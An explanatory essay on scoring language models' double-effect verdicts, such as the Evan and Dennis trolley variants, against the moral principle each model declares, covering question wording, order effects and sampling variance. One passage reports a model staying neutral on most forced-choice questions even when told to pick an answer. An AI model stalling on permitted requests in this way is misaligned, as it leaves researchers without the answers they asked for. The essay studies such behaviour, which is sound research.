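# Scoring AI double-effect verdicts against the model's own declared moral principles

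## Double effect, and why no single answer can be expected of every model

The doctrine of double effect is a principle in moral philosophy about acts that have both a good effect and a harmful one. Its adherents hold that a person may sometimes cause harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing some good, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. The usual example compares two wartime bombers. A tactical bomber destroys a munitions factory, knowing that the blast will also kill civilians who live beside it. A terror bomber kills the same number of civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. Many people think that only the tactical bomber may go ahead, even if both raids would shorten the war equally.

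Researchers now put dilemmas of this kind to large language models and record each model's verdict on whether the act is permissible. These verdicts are hard to score. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers that test the ethical competence of language models and found that 52 of them compare the models' answers with a reference standard, such as the judgments of crowdworkers or experts. They object that there is often no single correct answer where reasonable people disagree. Reasonable people disagree about double effect, so a test that treats one side's answer as correct only measures agreement with that side. An alternative is to ask the model which general principle it holds and then check whether its verdicts fit that principle.

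### What the doctrine permits

Philosophers usually credit the idea to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. Aquinas argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence, because the defender intends to save his own life and the attacker's death lies outside that intention. There was a limit: a defender who uses more violence than he needs acts unlawfully. Later Catholic writers turned the argument into a list of conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* includes the list that Joseph Mangan drew up in 1949, under which a person may perform an act with a good and a bad effect provided that:

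1. the act itself is good, or at least morally indifferent;
2. the agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one;
3. the bad effect is not what produces the good effect;
4. the agent has a serious enough reason for allowing the bad effect.

The terror bomber fails this test because the deaths are his way of ending the war. The tactical bomber does better, but he passes only if destroying the factory is important enough to justify the civilian deaths. Not intending a harm is never enough to justify it. A doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, however much he regrets the death. Plausible versions of the doctrine also require the agent to look for a less harmful way to reach the same end.

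The standard statement of double effect says only that causing harm as a side effect is sometimes permissible, because someone who accepts the principle can still condemn such a harm if the good is too small. People who accept it also differ over how strict to be about means. The traditional Catholic version bans killing an innocent person for the sake of a good end. A secular version says only that a reason strong enough to justify a harm as a side effect may not be strong enough to justify it as a means, so a very large good could justify both. Reaching a verdict on a particular case therefore also requires a judgment about how much is at stake.

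### Evan and Dennis

Psychologists have written pairs of short stories that differ, as far as possible, only in the role the harm plays. *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) includes one such pair. In the first story, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a moving boxcar. The boxcar hits the man and slows down, which saves five people further along the tracks. In the second, Dennis pulls a lever that diverts a boxcar from the main track, where it would hit five people, onto a side track. The lever also drops a man off a footbridge onto the side track, where the boxcar hits him.

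Both men act without touching the victim, and in both cases one person dies and five are saved. The cases differ in whether saving the five depends on the victim's fall. If he rolled clear, Evan's plan would fail and the five would die, while Dennis's plan would still succeed. Evan's story is therefore a means case and Dennis's a side-effect case. They form a matched pair, meaning that they are alike in every other respect the designer could control.

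Cushman and colleagues wrote companion stories to test other factors separately. Frank pushes the man off the footbridge by hand, so comparing him with Evan isolates physical contact. Jeff declines to pull a lever that would keep the man from falling, so comparing him with Evan isolates the difference between action and omission. The familiar trolley problem mixes contact with intention because it usually compares pushing a man off a bridge with turning a switch. Participants rated each act on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory), and on average they rated Evan's act less permissible than Dennis's.

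The two cases are still not perfectly matched. Dennis's lever diverts the boxcar, whereas Evan's leaves it on course and puts a man in its way. Someone who finds it easier to justify diverting a danger than placing a person in front of one could permit Dennis's act and forbid Evan's without considering intention.

It is also unclear whether Evan intends a death at all, since he needs a body on the track but would be just as content if the man survived. This is the problem of closeness, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nobody has clearly solved it. Warren Quinn proposed asking instead whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in something in order to further his purpose by way of that involvement, which Evan does and Dennis does not. Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, argues that pushing a man off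 a footbridge to stop a trolley is not intentional killing, because the pusher's means is the obstruction of the track and the death is a side effect. Moschella holds that the push is wrong because it is unfair to force the man to do this against his will. The same reasoning would apply to Evan. So two defenders of double effect can agree that Evan acts wrongly but disagree about whether the doctrine is the reason.

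### The dispute over intention

McMahan's *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (2009) reports that until about 1970 most moral philosophers accepted that the intention behind an act can affect whether it is permissible. By 2009 double effect had probably become a minority position. As an editor of *Ethics* between 2000 and 2007, McMahan read submissions in which junior philosophers dismissed it in a footnote.

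Opponents of double effect hold different views. Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes, and most of them have always held that a person may intend a harm when it is necessary for the greatest good. For them, Evan's and Dennis's acts are either both permissible or both impermissible, since in each case five people are saved and one dies. On this no-difference view, whether a harm is a means or a side effect does not affect permissibility when the outcomes are equal.

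Others think that intention affects how we should judge the agent but not whether the act is permissible. T. M. Scanlon argues for this in the first part of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, with an example adapted from Judith Jarvis Thomson. A commander asks the prime minister whether a raid on a munitions plant would be morally permissible, given that it will kill a certain number of civilians. It would be absurd for the prime minister to reply that this depends on what the commander intends. The commander needs an answer about the plant and the civilians. His reasons become relevant when other people judge how he made the decision.

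Scanlon rejects double effect, but he still thinks some means cases and side-effect cases deserve different verdicts. Suppose a hospital has enough of a drug to save either one patient or five others. It may give the drug to the five. Now suppose the five need organ transplants instead, and the one patient's organs will save them if he goes without the drug and dies. Scanlon agrees with the common judgment that the hospital may not withhold the drug. On his account, the prospect of organs does not justify an exception to the requirement to give aid, and the doctors' intention is irrelevant. A person can therefore reject double effect and still draw the line in the same place as someone who accepts it.

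McMahan, who defends the relevance of intention, answers that nobody has to decide what to do by inspecting his own motives. A terror bomber who asks whether he may drop his bombs already has a reason for dropping them, and he may want to know whether he may do it for that reason, which he may not. McMahan also argues from the distinction between killing and letting die, which many of the critics accept. If you could save a stranger from a murderer only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of your bones, you may decline. Suppose also that the stranger's organs could save several other people, and that the murderer might damage them. Most non-consequentialists would say that you may not shoot the stranger first to keep the organs usable, although he would die at the same time anyway. If they are right, a fact about the agent's role can make an act impermissible even when the victim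 is no worse off, which makes it harder to dismiss intention as merely a fact about the agent. Consequentialists can escape this argument by accepting that you may shoot.

Uwe Steinhoff (2018), in *The Secret to the Success of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, argues that the pairs of examples defenders rely on do not hold everything except intention equal, and that pairs which do so undermine the doctrine. In one such pair, a person pursuing a just cause throws a grenade at a spot in front of a pedestrian, either intending the pedestrian's death or only foreseeing it. Steinhoff finds no moral difference between the two throws. Moschella does, and thinks that any reader who misses it does so because the story is too vague. It doesn't say what the cause is or why the thrower cannot warn the pedestrian and wait. In Moschella's own pair, someone who thinks a politician's policies are harmful diverts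 a trolley from five people onto a track where the politician is stuck. Moschella holds that the act is right if the person wants only to save the five, but wrong if the person also wants the politician dead, even though the physical events are the same. Steinhoff's complaint about the standard pairs is persuasive, and it applies to Evan and Dennis. His stronger claim, that the moral difference disappears when only intention varies, rests on a reaction that Moschella does not share.

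### Two fixed rules and a conditional one

Scoring a model's verdicts on Evan and Dennis requires a rule. Under the must-match rule, a model passes if it gives both cases the same verdict, and under the must-differ rule, it passes if the verdicts differ. With yes-or-no answers, every model passes one rule and fails the other, so the choice of rule decides the result.

Fixed scoring rules work well when nobody disputes the moral weight of the thing that varies. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that adding emotionally negative but irrelevant material to everyday moral scenarios made models less likely to choose the pro-social option, and it is fair to count that as a fault. The opposite rule, that the verdict should change, suits a case in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025). People think it much less moral to campaign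 for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, whereas the language models rated the two campaigns as about equally moral.

The dispute over Evan and Dennis is about how much the difference between their cases matters. The must-match rule penalises a model that forbids Evan's act and permits Dennis's, as one would expect a believer in double effect to do. The penalty is fair only if the no-difference view is true. Rejecting double effect is not enough to justify the penalty, because someone who reasons as Scanlon does may still judge two cases differently for other reasons.

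The must-differ rule presupposes double effect and much else. It penalises consequentialists who permit both acts and anyone who forbids both. The second position has serious defenders, including Thomson, who eventually concluded that a bystander may not even switch a trolley from five people to one. A believer in double effect could also fail, by holding that saving five lives is not reason enough for what Dennis does. A model that permits Evan's act and forbids Dennis's would pass, although no party to the dispute defends that combination. A tester cannot settle the matter by majority either, since the philosophers in McMahan's account lean against the doctrine, while Cushman and colleagues' participants leaned, on average, towards it.

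A tester might avoid the dispute by choosing the principle for the model. The benchmark *CORDA* (2026) does this by supplying a moral hierarchy for the model to apply. Models followed the hierarchy more readily when the harm came through a lever than in a transplant case that called for more direct harm. Such a test measures how well a model applies a principle it is given, and a model may do badly because it favours a different one.

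The conditional alternative takes the principle from the model. The tester asks the model, apart from any case, whether it matters to permissibility that a harm is a means or a side effect. The tester then works out which verdicts the declared principle predicts for the matched pair and compares them with the verdicts the model gave. A model that declares the no-difference view should treat Evan and Dennis alike. A model that declares double effect, and accepts that five lives are reason enough for Dennis's act but not for Evan's, should permit the first and forbid the second. Either model can pass or fail, because the standard is conditional consistency, meaning agreement between a model's verdicts and what its declared principle predicts. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, give a general version of this requirement, in which a system's policy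 is coherent if its verdicts stay the same across situations that share every feature relevant to its target, and respond to changes that the target makes decisive. Whether the change from a means to a side effect is decisive depends on the principle, so the tester must know the principle to know whether the verdict ought to change.

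## Asking a model which principle it holds

To check a model for conditional consistency, a tester first needs the model's declared principle. Language models readily answer general questions about morality, but their answers can change with the format of the question, the order of the options and the day of the test. A single reply is therefore weak evidence that a model holds a principle.

### Four question formats

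In the most open format, a free statement, the tester asks how the model judges acts that harm one person to help several, without offering any options. Röttger and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, studied tests of models' political opinions and concluded that open-ended formats generally seem preferable to multiple choice, though they warned against drawing general claims about a model's opinions from either format. A free answer can include a view that the tester did not think to offer, such as Scanlon's.

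A model's free answer can also be too vague to use. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) gave eight models the trolley problem and its footbridge version. Seven would throw the lever and six refused to push the man, and the paper concludes that the models gave weight to both personal force and intention. An answer that mentions both doesn't settle how the model would judge Evan, who touches nobody. Free answers also have to be sorted into categories. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected free-form advice on everyday conflicts and had another model sort it into five verdicts. Two people who sorted a sample of 100 answers by hand agreed with each other on only 66%.

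Alternatively, the tester can write out a principle and ask how far the model agrees with it. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) does this with the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire that psychologists designed for people. Respondents rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and four concern harming some people for the benefit of others. One of the four accepts the death of innocent people as collateral damage, and another accepts harm to an innocent person as a "necessary means" of helping several others. A believer in double effect could accept the first and reject the second. The benchmark averages all four, so its score cannot distinguish that person from someone who gives both a middling rating. A tester interested in double effect has to ask directly about the difference between harm as a side effect and harm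 as a means.

Yes-or-no questions introduce their own bias. People tend to agree with survey statements, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models for the same tendency, using questions about legal texts. In English, turning a neutral choice between two options into a yes-or-no question raised the number of answers equivalent to the second option ("no") by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. When asked whether they *disagreed* with a statement, four of the five still leaned towards "no", even though "no" now meant that they agreed. A model with this bias might reject both the statement that harm is harder to justify as a means and the statement that the difference does not matter. The tester should put both statements to the model, and should not count two rejections as a declaration.

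Models may also be reluctant to endorse unattractive principles. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) compared models' direct ratings of moral propositions with positions estimated from their choices. Most models under-reported their agreement with proposals that compromise individual rights for collective benefit, such as using personal data without consent. One small model, Llama 3.2-1B, answered 0 to every direct question, although its choices implied more moderate positions. A model might similarly decline to endorse the view that a person's death may serve as a means to saving others, yet give verdicts that fit it.

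Asking a model to choose between rival principles avoids the yes-or-no bias, but only if the options state the principles precisely. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and took "yes" to mean that the model preferred utilitarian ethics to an ethics of duties. A believer in double effect could also say yes, with a case like Dennis's in mind. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 said yes. It then chose to swerve a car into one pedestrian to save five, but not into two, and the study counted the second choice as a departure from the model's principle. But if the "yes" expressed a strict version of double effect, on which saving five does not justify killing two, both choices were consistent with it.

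The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman surveyed professional philosophers using a question with three possible answers, quoted in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012). The question describes killing one person as a means to saving several, and then a death that is an unavoidable side effect of saving several, without naming double effect. It ends, "Is the first morally better, worse, or the same as the second?" Someone who accepts double effect should answer "worse", and someone who holds the no-difference view should answer "same". No party to the dispute holds that the first is better, so a model that often answers "better" has probably misread the question or is answering at random.

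This wording needs some repair before a tester can use it to predict verdicts. The question is about which act is morally worse, but the verdicts are about permissibility. Someone who agrees with Scanlon could think worse of an agent who intends a death without thinking the act any less permissible. A better question is whether it can be wrong to cause a harm as a means when it would be permissible to cause the same harm as a side effect, for the same good. The tester also needs a follow-up question about how much good would be enough to justify harm as a means, because a model that bans harmful means absolutely and a model that only requires a stronger reason for them would both answer "worse".

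Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, added a companion question in the same format, asking whether it is better, worse or the same to harm someone in a personal, face-to-face way. This question is worth including for models too, because a model that mainly objects to physical contact might otherwise express that objection by answering "worse" to the question about means.

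### Wording, order and repetition

In both studies, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about the principle after participants had judged the cases. Respondents may then pick a principle to suit the verdicts they have just given, as some philosophers in the earlier study appear to have done. A tester can avoid this with a model by opening a fresh conversation for the principle question and another for each case. Gu and colleagues call this a cold start. They found it necessary because a model that can see its earlier answer often gives later answers that match it, so high consistency might show only that the model could see its previous reply.

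Even a fresh conversation is a particular setting, and the setting can change a model's answers. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models comparing countries and other outcomes. The models made these choices either in reply to a bare question or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The writing task changed the choices far more than rephrasing the question did. All five models favoured countries of the Global North more in reply to the bare question than they did across the settings taken together. The study didn't ask about moral principles, but the result suggests that a tester should collect the declaration and the verdicts in the same setting. If a model works under a system prompt (the standing instructions that a company gives it), both steps should include that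 prompt.

The question should describe the distinction without using the name "double effect", because models are trained on a lot of writing about the doctrine and the name may prompt a textbook summary. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) shows how much such details can affect verdicts. When a prompt only named the trolley problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?", OpenAI's GPT-4o answered yes 14% of the time and gave no clear answer 69% of the time. When the prompt described the situation in full, GPT-4o answered yes every time. When the prompt kept the name but asked whether it was morally permissible to pull the lever, GPT-4o answered yes 99% of the time.

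Both steps also have to use the same moral vocabulary. In Himmelreich's footbridge prompts, GPT-4o-mini never answered that the user should push the man when the prompt described the scene, but 92% of its answers to another version were that pushing is permissible. Those answers may be consistent, since an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. They may also reflect a bias toward answering yes, because the same model kept answering yes on the trolley problem after Himmelreich swapped the meanings of yes and no.

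Changing the order of the options can change the answer too. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, such as an act of disloyalty or an act of physical harm, and worked out from the answers how each model ranked the principles behind the violations. Reversing the order of each pair changed the ranking, or the point at which no ranking was possible, in 26 of 30 sets.

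*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested similar changes to survey questions, including the direction of the scale and whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. A common remedy is to average the answers over such changes, as Marraffini and colleagues did with six versions of their instructions, some of which reversed the scale. But averaging can hide the problem. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all their sets, four of the five models appeared to share nearly the same ranking of moral principles, and that ranking matched none of the individual sets. A tester should therefore examine the results for each ordering separately before combining them.

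Models also vary when nothing in the prompt changes, because they usually choose their words partly at random. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured this by asking for 15 independent verdicts on the same case and computing the normalised entropy of the answers:

NE = −(1 / log *K*) × Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

*K* is the number of possible answers and *p*ₖ is the share of samples that gave answer *k*. The result is 0 if all the samples agree and 1 if they are spread evenly across all the answers. With three possible answers, a split of 12 to 3 between two of them gives about 0.46. On everyday dilemmas, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043 and DeepSeek V3 averaged 0.157. The less consistent a model was on repeated samples, the more often its verdicts changed when the story was reworded.

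Low entropy on one prompt is not enough. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied the task, for example by asking for the explanation before the verdict or by removing the instructions, only 35.7% of verdicts matched across all three set-ups. Testers should also spread their samples over several days. Himmelreich sent GPT-4o the same prompt nine days apart, and the share of yes answers fell from 30% to 14%.

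Before seeing any verdicts, the tester should decide how stable the answers must be. Marraffini and colleagues discarded 5 of their 30 measurements because the answers varied too much, but they chose the cut-off by looking at a chart of their own results. Wasson and colleagues used two thresholds that are easier to defend. The weaker one required at least half of a model's choices on every pair to follow a single ranking, and the stricter one required at least nine tenths. The models met the weaker threshold in 36 of 60 sets and the stricter one in 8.

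For the three-option question, a tester could use ten wordings, all six orders of the options and 15 samples of each combination, which makes 900 answers. The model would count as declaring the no-difference view if at least nine tenths of its answers were "same" within every wording and within every order. Applying the rule to each combination of wording and order would be too strict, because a model that gives one answer 95% of the time would, by chance, give it fewer than 14 times out of 15 on about one combination in six. If a model gives one answer more than half the time but misses the higher threshold, the tester should report it as leaning towards that principle.

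### "It depends", refusals and mixtures

Philosophers do not always pick a side, and *The Survey questions*, from PhilPapers' survey of their views, lists useful alternatives. Respondents could accept or lean towards an option, accept both, reject both or take an intermediate view. They could also answer that the question was too unclear, that there was no fact of the matter, or that they were undecided. Respondents to the 2020 edition complained that the main options were often neither exclusive nor exhaustive. PhilPapers' *Editors' thoughts* concedes this and adds that the options meant to deal with it were not obvious to every respondent. A tester who wants a model to use such answers should list them beside the others.

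If a model answers "It depends", the tester should ask what it depends on, because the answer can be substantive. If the model answers that a large enough good justifies a harmful means, but that a smaller good would justify the same harm as a side effect, it has declared a form of double effect. If it answers that the verdict depends on whether the victim consented, the tester can ask again and specify that the victim did not. A model that still names no condition has not declared a principle, so the tester has nothing to compare its verdicts with.

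Models that declare no principle can be numerous or important enough to affect the results. Gu and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed neutral on about 84% of their general questions, even when told to pick one of two answers, though it did choose when given concrete scenarios. They excluded the model from their analysis, which was reasonable for measuring deviation from a stated principle. But a study that reports only the models that declare a principle may give a misleading picture of models in general, so the results should include the share that declared none.

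A model's refusal to answer may have little to do with morality. Himmelreich attributes GPT-4o's refusals to the wording "Should I…?", which sounds like a request for advice, and notes that they disappeared when the wording changed. The tester should therefore try other wordings before recording that a model declines to take a position.

A model may also answer "worse" in 60% of samples and "same" in the other 40%. This could mean that it has no settled view, or that it draws on more than one. Wasson and colleagues tested whether a mixture of complete rankings could explain their models' choices, and it could in only 13 of 60 sets. They also cite an argument that models with many users ought to accommodate several sets of moral commitments. Whether the model has no settled view or several, it would be wrong to record the majority answer as its principle, because that would ignore 40% of its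 answers.

Researchers often avoid these complications by allowing only two answers. If a model has no preference between them, something else settles the choice, such as the order of the options or a slight difference in wording. The tester then records a principle the model does not hold, and may report that the model's verdicts violate it. Looking at the model's probabilities for the two answers doesn't solve this. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, point out that a model may assign far more probability to a reply that declines to choose than to either option.

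### Letting models decline to choose

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, January 2026) compares the values that 24 models endorse in the abstract (stated preferences) with the values they favour in concrete dilemmas (revealed preferences). It uses 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and care, that earlier researchers had drawn from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI.

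For the stated preferences, the researchers presented the values two at a time and asked the model which should generally take priority. Every pair appeared in both orders, across five question templates. In the forced version, the model had to choose one value. In the expanded version, it could also call the two equal, say that it depends, or say that it could not decide. They ranked the values by how often each one won, leaving out the neutral answers.

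The revealed preferences came from 3,000 dilemmas, each with two possible actions, in which the model plays an AI system in a setting such as a clinical trial. Another model had identified the values that supported each action. When the tested model chose an action, the values behind it scored a win and the values behind the rejected action scored a loss. The researchers used these results to calculate Elo ratings, as in chess, and ranked the values from 1 to 16. The dilemmas also came in a forced and an expanded version, and the rankings again left out neutral answers. The researchers compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when they are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

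| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely between models |
| "Equal" and "depends" allowed | Forced | Rose markedly; about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| "Equal" and "depends" allowed | "Equal" and "depends" allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

In the expanded version of the stated questions, between 48.2% and 100% of a model's answers were neutral. Mahajan and colleagues think that agreement rose because the neutral options filtered out weak preferences, leaving only the comparisons where a model took a side in the stated ranking. This is plausible, and it supports offering "it depends" in the question about double effect. But the gain applies only to the comparisons that remained, so it does not show that the models' weaker preferences also match their choices.

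The collapse in the last row is weak evidence of inconsistency, because some models gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas and their revealed rankings rested on the few choices that remained. The researchers call the correlation unreliable in these conditions, and left out models that were neutral more than 99% of the time. A model that answers "depends" to both the abstract question and the dilemma has not contradicted itself. A tester should also not choose the set-up that gives the highest agreement, since the test is meant to measure how much agreement there is.

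Mahajan and colleagues then tried to close the gap by giving each model its own stated ranking. They listed the 16 values in the system prompt in strict order of priority, with definitions, and told the model to choose the action supported by the higher-ranked value. A few models, such as Ministral-3B and Gemma-3-4B, improved modestly. Many followed their stated rankings less often than before, and the Claude models consistently did worse.

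The researchers suggest that a list of values in the prompt is often too weak to override a model's existing tendencies, and may interfere with its decisions. They cite earlier work by Liu and colleagues in which the same technique improved alignment by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six. The strict ordering may be part of the problem. The stated rankings left out every answer of "equal" or "depends", which made up nearly half or more of each model's answers. Yet the prompt told each model that a higher value always defeats a lower one, a much stronger principle than the model had declared.

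## What each declared principle predicts for a pair of cases

A tester can easily read more into a principle than the model declared, as Mahajan and colleagues' strict ranking of values shows. The same mistake is easy to make with double effect, because people state it in several versions of different strength, and most of them don't settle the verdicts on any one pair. To derive a prediction, the tester needs to know exactly what the principle says and how the model understands the two cases.

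### Three strengths of double effect

Under the standard "sometimes" statement, there are some harms a person may cause as a side effect but not as a means. If a model declares this and then permits both Evan's act and Dennis's, its verdicts are consistent with the declaration, because saving five lives may justify even a harmful means. Forbidding both is also consistent, because five lives may be too few to justify either act. The distinction could always matter in some other pair, so no single pair can refute the declaration. The no-difference view is much easier to refute because it covers every pair with equal outcomes, so differing verdicts on one such pair contradict it. A tester who accepts the "sometimes" form as it stands would therefore favor the doctrine's supporters, since only its opponents could fail the test.

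In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) translate models' answers to moral questions into modal logic, which has symbols for obligatory, permissible and forbidden, and then search the resulting statements for contradictions. Even in this form, "Evan's act is forbidden" and "Dennis's act is permissible" do not contradict each other, because they concern different acts. They contradict only when the tester adds a premise linking the acts, such as that acts with equal outcomes are either both permissible or both forbidden. The declared principle has to supply that premise, and a principle in the "sometimes" form doesn't.

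Other statements of the doctrine are comparative. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, describes a "stronger presumption against" intended harm, and for Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, the choices that the doctrine rules against are harder to justify. The comparison becomes exact if the good can be counted in lives. Let *s* be the smallest number of lives for which the model would permit killing one person as a side effect, and let *m* be the smallest number for which it would permit killing one person as a means. The comparative form says that *m* is greater than *s*. For a matched pair in which *n* lives are at stake, it predicts:

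- if *n* < *s*, the model forbids both acts;
- if *s* ≤ *n* < *m*, the model forbids the means case and permits the side-effect case;
- if *n* ≥ *m*, the model permits both acts.

The no-difference view sets *m* equal to *s*, so the middle band disappears. If a model declares only the comparative form, its declaration doesn't specify where five lives fall relative to *m* and *s*. The tester can then predict only that the model will never permit the means case while forbidding the side-effect case.

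If the model gives ratings, a declaration that harm is worse as a means predicts a lower rating for the means case. The gap may be small. Cushman and colleagues found that participants rated Evan's act 0.50 points below Dennis's on average, on the seven-point scale where 4 means permissible. In four of the five other pairs they used to test the same distinction, the gap was between 0.24 and 0.30. Differences of this size need not turn a "yes" into a "no". The scale also hides some differences, since anyone who thinks two acts are simply permissible should give both a 4, even if one was harder to justify. A tester scoring a comparative declaration should therefore ask how bad each act is as well as whether it is permissible.

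Only a strict form of double effect predicts a pattern for every pair. The strict form forbids killing one person as a means and permits killing one as a side effect when the good is large enough. This makes *m* infinite, so the model should forbid the means case however many lives are at stake. Strictly ordered rules are also convenient for testers, because every dilemma then has a best action. In its version of the footbridge case, *CORDA* gives the model two rules in order of priority: cause no direct physical harm to humans, and minimise the number of humans harmed. The benchmark weights each rule more heavily than all the rules below it together. With two rules that an action either keeps or breaks, the weights can be as simple as 2 and 1, so refusing to push the man scores 2/3 and pushing him scores 1/3. But someone still has to decide what counts as direct physical harm, and *CORDA*'s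 designers do this for each scenario. The wording of the rule leaves it unclear whether it covers Evan, who drops a man off a bridge by pulling a lever.

Pressing models towards the strict form because it is easier to test would be a mistake. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models to state their safety policies and compared the statements with the models' behaviour. Mittal demanded concrete, testable criteria and warned the models that a test would follow. Mittal acknowledges that such questions may push models into more absolute commitments than they would otherwise make, which would exaggerate their inconsistency. A tester of double effect should offer the "sometimes", comparative and strict forms side by side, and accept a weaker one if the model selects it.

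### Declarations and their predictions

The table below covers the positions a model is most likely to declare. The predictions concern permissibility and assume that the model classifies the harm to Evan's victim as a means and the harm to Dennis's victim as a side effect.

| Declared principle | On any matched pair, the model should… | On Evan and Dennis, the model should… |
|---|---|---|
| Strict double effect | forbid the means case, and permit the side-effect case if the good is large enough | forbid Evan's act, and permit Dennis's if five lives are enough |
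| Comparative double effect | never permit the means case alone, and judge it worse | give any pattern except permitting Evan's act alone |
| "Sometimes" double effect | (no prediction for a single pair) | (no prediction) |
| No-difference view | give the same verdict on both | permit both or forbid both |
| Intention matters to blame only | give the same verdict on both, though it may blame the agent more in the means case | permit both or forbid both, unless some other difference matters to it |
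| Physical contact matters | give different verdicts only if one case involves contact and the other does not | give the same verdict on both |
| Diverting an existing threat is easier to justify | give different verdicts only if one agent diverts a threat and the other does not | forbid Evan's act and permit Dennis's, or give the same verdict on both |
| No stable declaration | (no prediction) | (no prediction) |

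A label such as "utilitarian" cannot replace one of these statements. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, asked five models for a verdict, an ethical framework chosen from a list and a one-sentence principle, all in the same reply. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 permitted diverting a trolley from five workers to one and called its reasoning utilitarian. Its principle was to minimise the loss of life when every option involves harm. But it also mentioned in its explanation that diverting the trolley uses the worker as a means less directly than some other trolley cases do. Under the principle, a bystander should push a man off a footbridge to save five, whereas the explanation gives a reason against pushing him. A tester who recorded only "utilitarian" would predict that GPT-5.5 treats Evan and Dennis alike, although its explanation suggests that it might not.

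If a model declares Scanlon's view, that intention matters only to blame, the tester should ask whether the act in each case was permissible and whether the agent is to blame. If the tester asks only whether Evan acted wrongly, the model's answer could be about either one. The tester should also ask whether the two acts differ in any other way that affects permissibility, as Scanlon thinks they sometimes do.

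Other features could also matter, and *MoCa* (2023) lists some that psychologists have studied, including whether the agent is personally involved in producing the harm, whether the harm would have happened anyway, and whether the agent acts on the source of the danger or on its victim. Physical contact can outweigh the distinction between means and side effects. Cushman and colleagues found an average gap of 1.07 points between Evan and Frank, who pushes the man by hand, about twice the gap between Evan and Dennis. *Pushing moral buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009) tested personal force, meaning force that the agent's own muscles exert on the victim, and found that its effect on people's judgments depends entirely on intention. A model might declare a similar principle, that personal force makes harming someone as a means worse but makes no difference when the harm is a side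 effect. That model should treat Evan and Dennis alike, since neither uses personal force on the victim, but may judge Frank more harshly than either.

The prediction about diverting threats is uncertain because Dennis's lever also drops a man in front of the boxcar. A principle that allows people to divert a danger would permit pulling the lever, but a principle against placing anyone in the path of a danger might forbid it, along with Evan's act. The tester has to ask the model which principle it means.

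Two rows of the table have no predictions, and a tester should leave those models unscored on the pair. Mittal's audit treated safety policies similarly. A separate model sorted each policy into one of four types. An absolute policy requires refusing every request of a given kind, a conditional policy allows exceptions under stated conditions, an adaptive policy also depends on how the user frames the request, and an opaque policy is too vague to test. Each type except the opaque one came with fixed predictions. When a harmless-looking request did not clearly meet the exception in a conditional policy, Mittal marked it unpredictable and left it out of the score.

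### Means or side effect?

Strict double effect forbids killing as a means, and a model can apply it only if it recognises when a killing is a means. Models sometimes fail at this. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 could not reliably distinguish harm as a means from harm as a side effect when writing dilemmas. The tester should therefore ask the model how it classes the harm in each case before holding it to its principle.

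In Mittal's audit, DeepSeek-V3.1 declared that it refuses all requests for religious proselytising, then wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism when asked. Mittal checked that the request belonged in the category and counted a violation, but didn't ask the model whether writing such a post counts as proselytising. If it would have said no, the fault is an odd interpretation of the rule, which is different from ignoring it.

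Whether a harm is a means is partly a factual question. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) define a harm as a means if the good effect would not happen without the people and objects involved in the harm. Without the man on the footbridge, Evan's boxcar would run on and kill the five, whereas Dennis's is already on the side track, so the five would still be saved. They concede that the definition is far from perfect, but it lets the tester ask a question with a correct answer: "If the man had not been there, would pulling the lever still have saved the five?" A model that answers "yes" for Evan has misread the story, so its verdict on that pair is not evidence about its principles.

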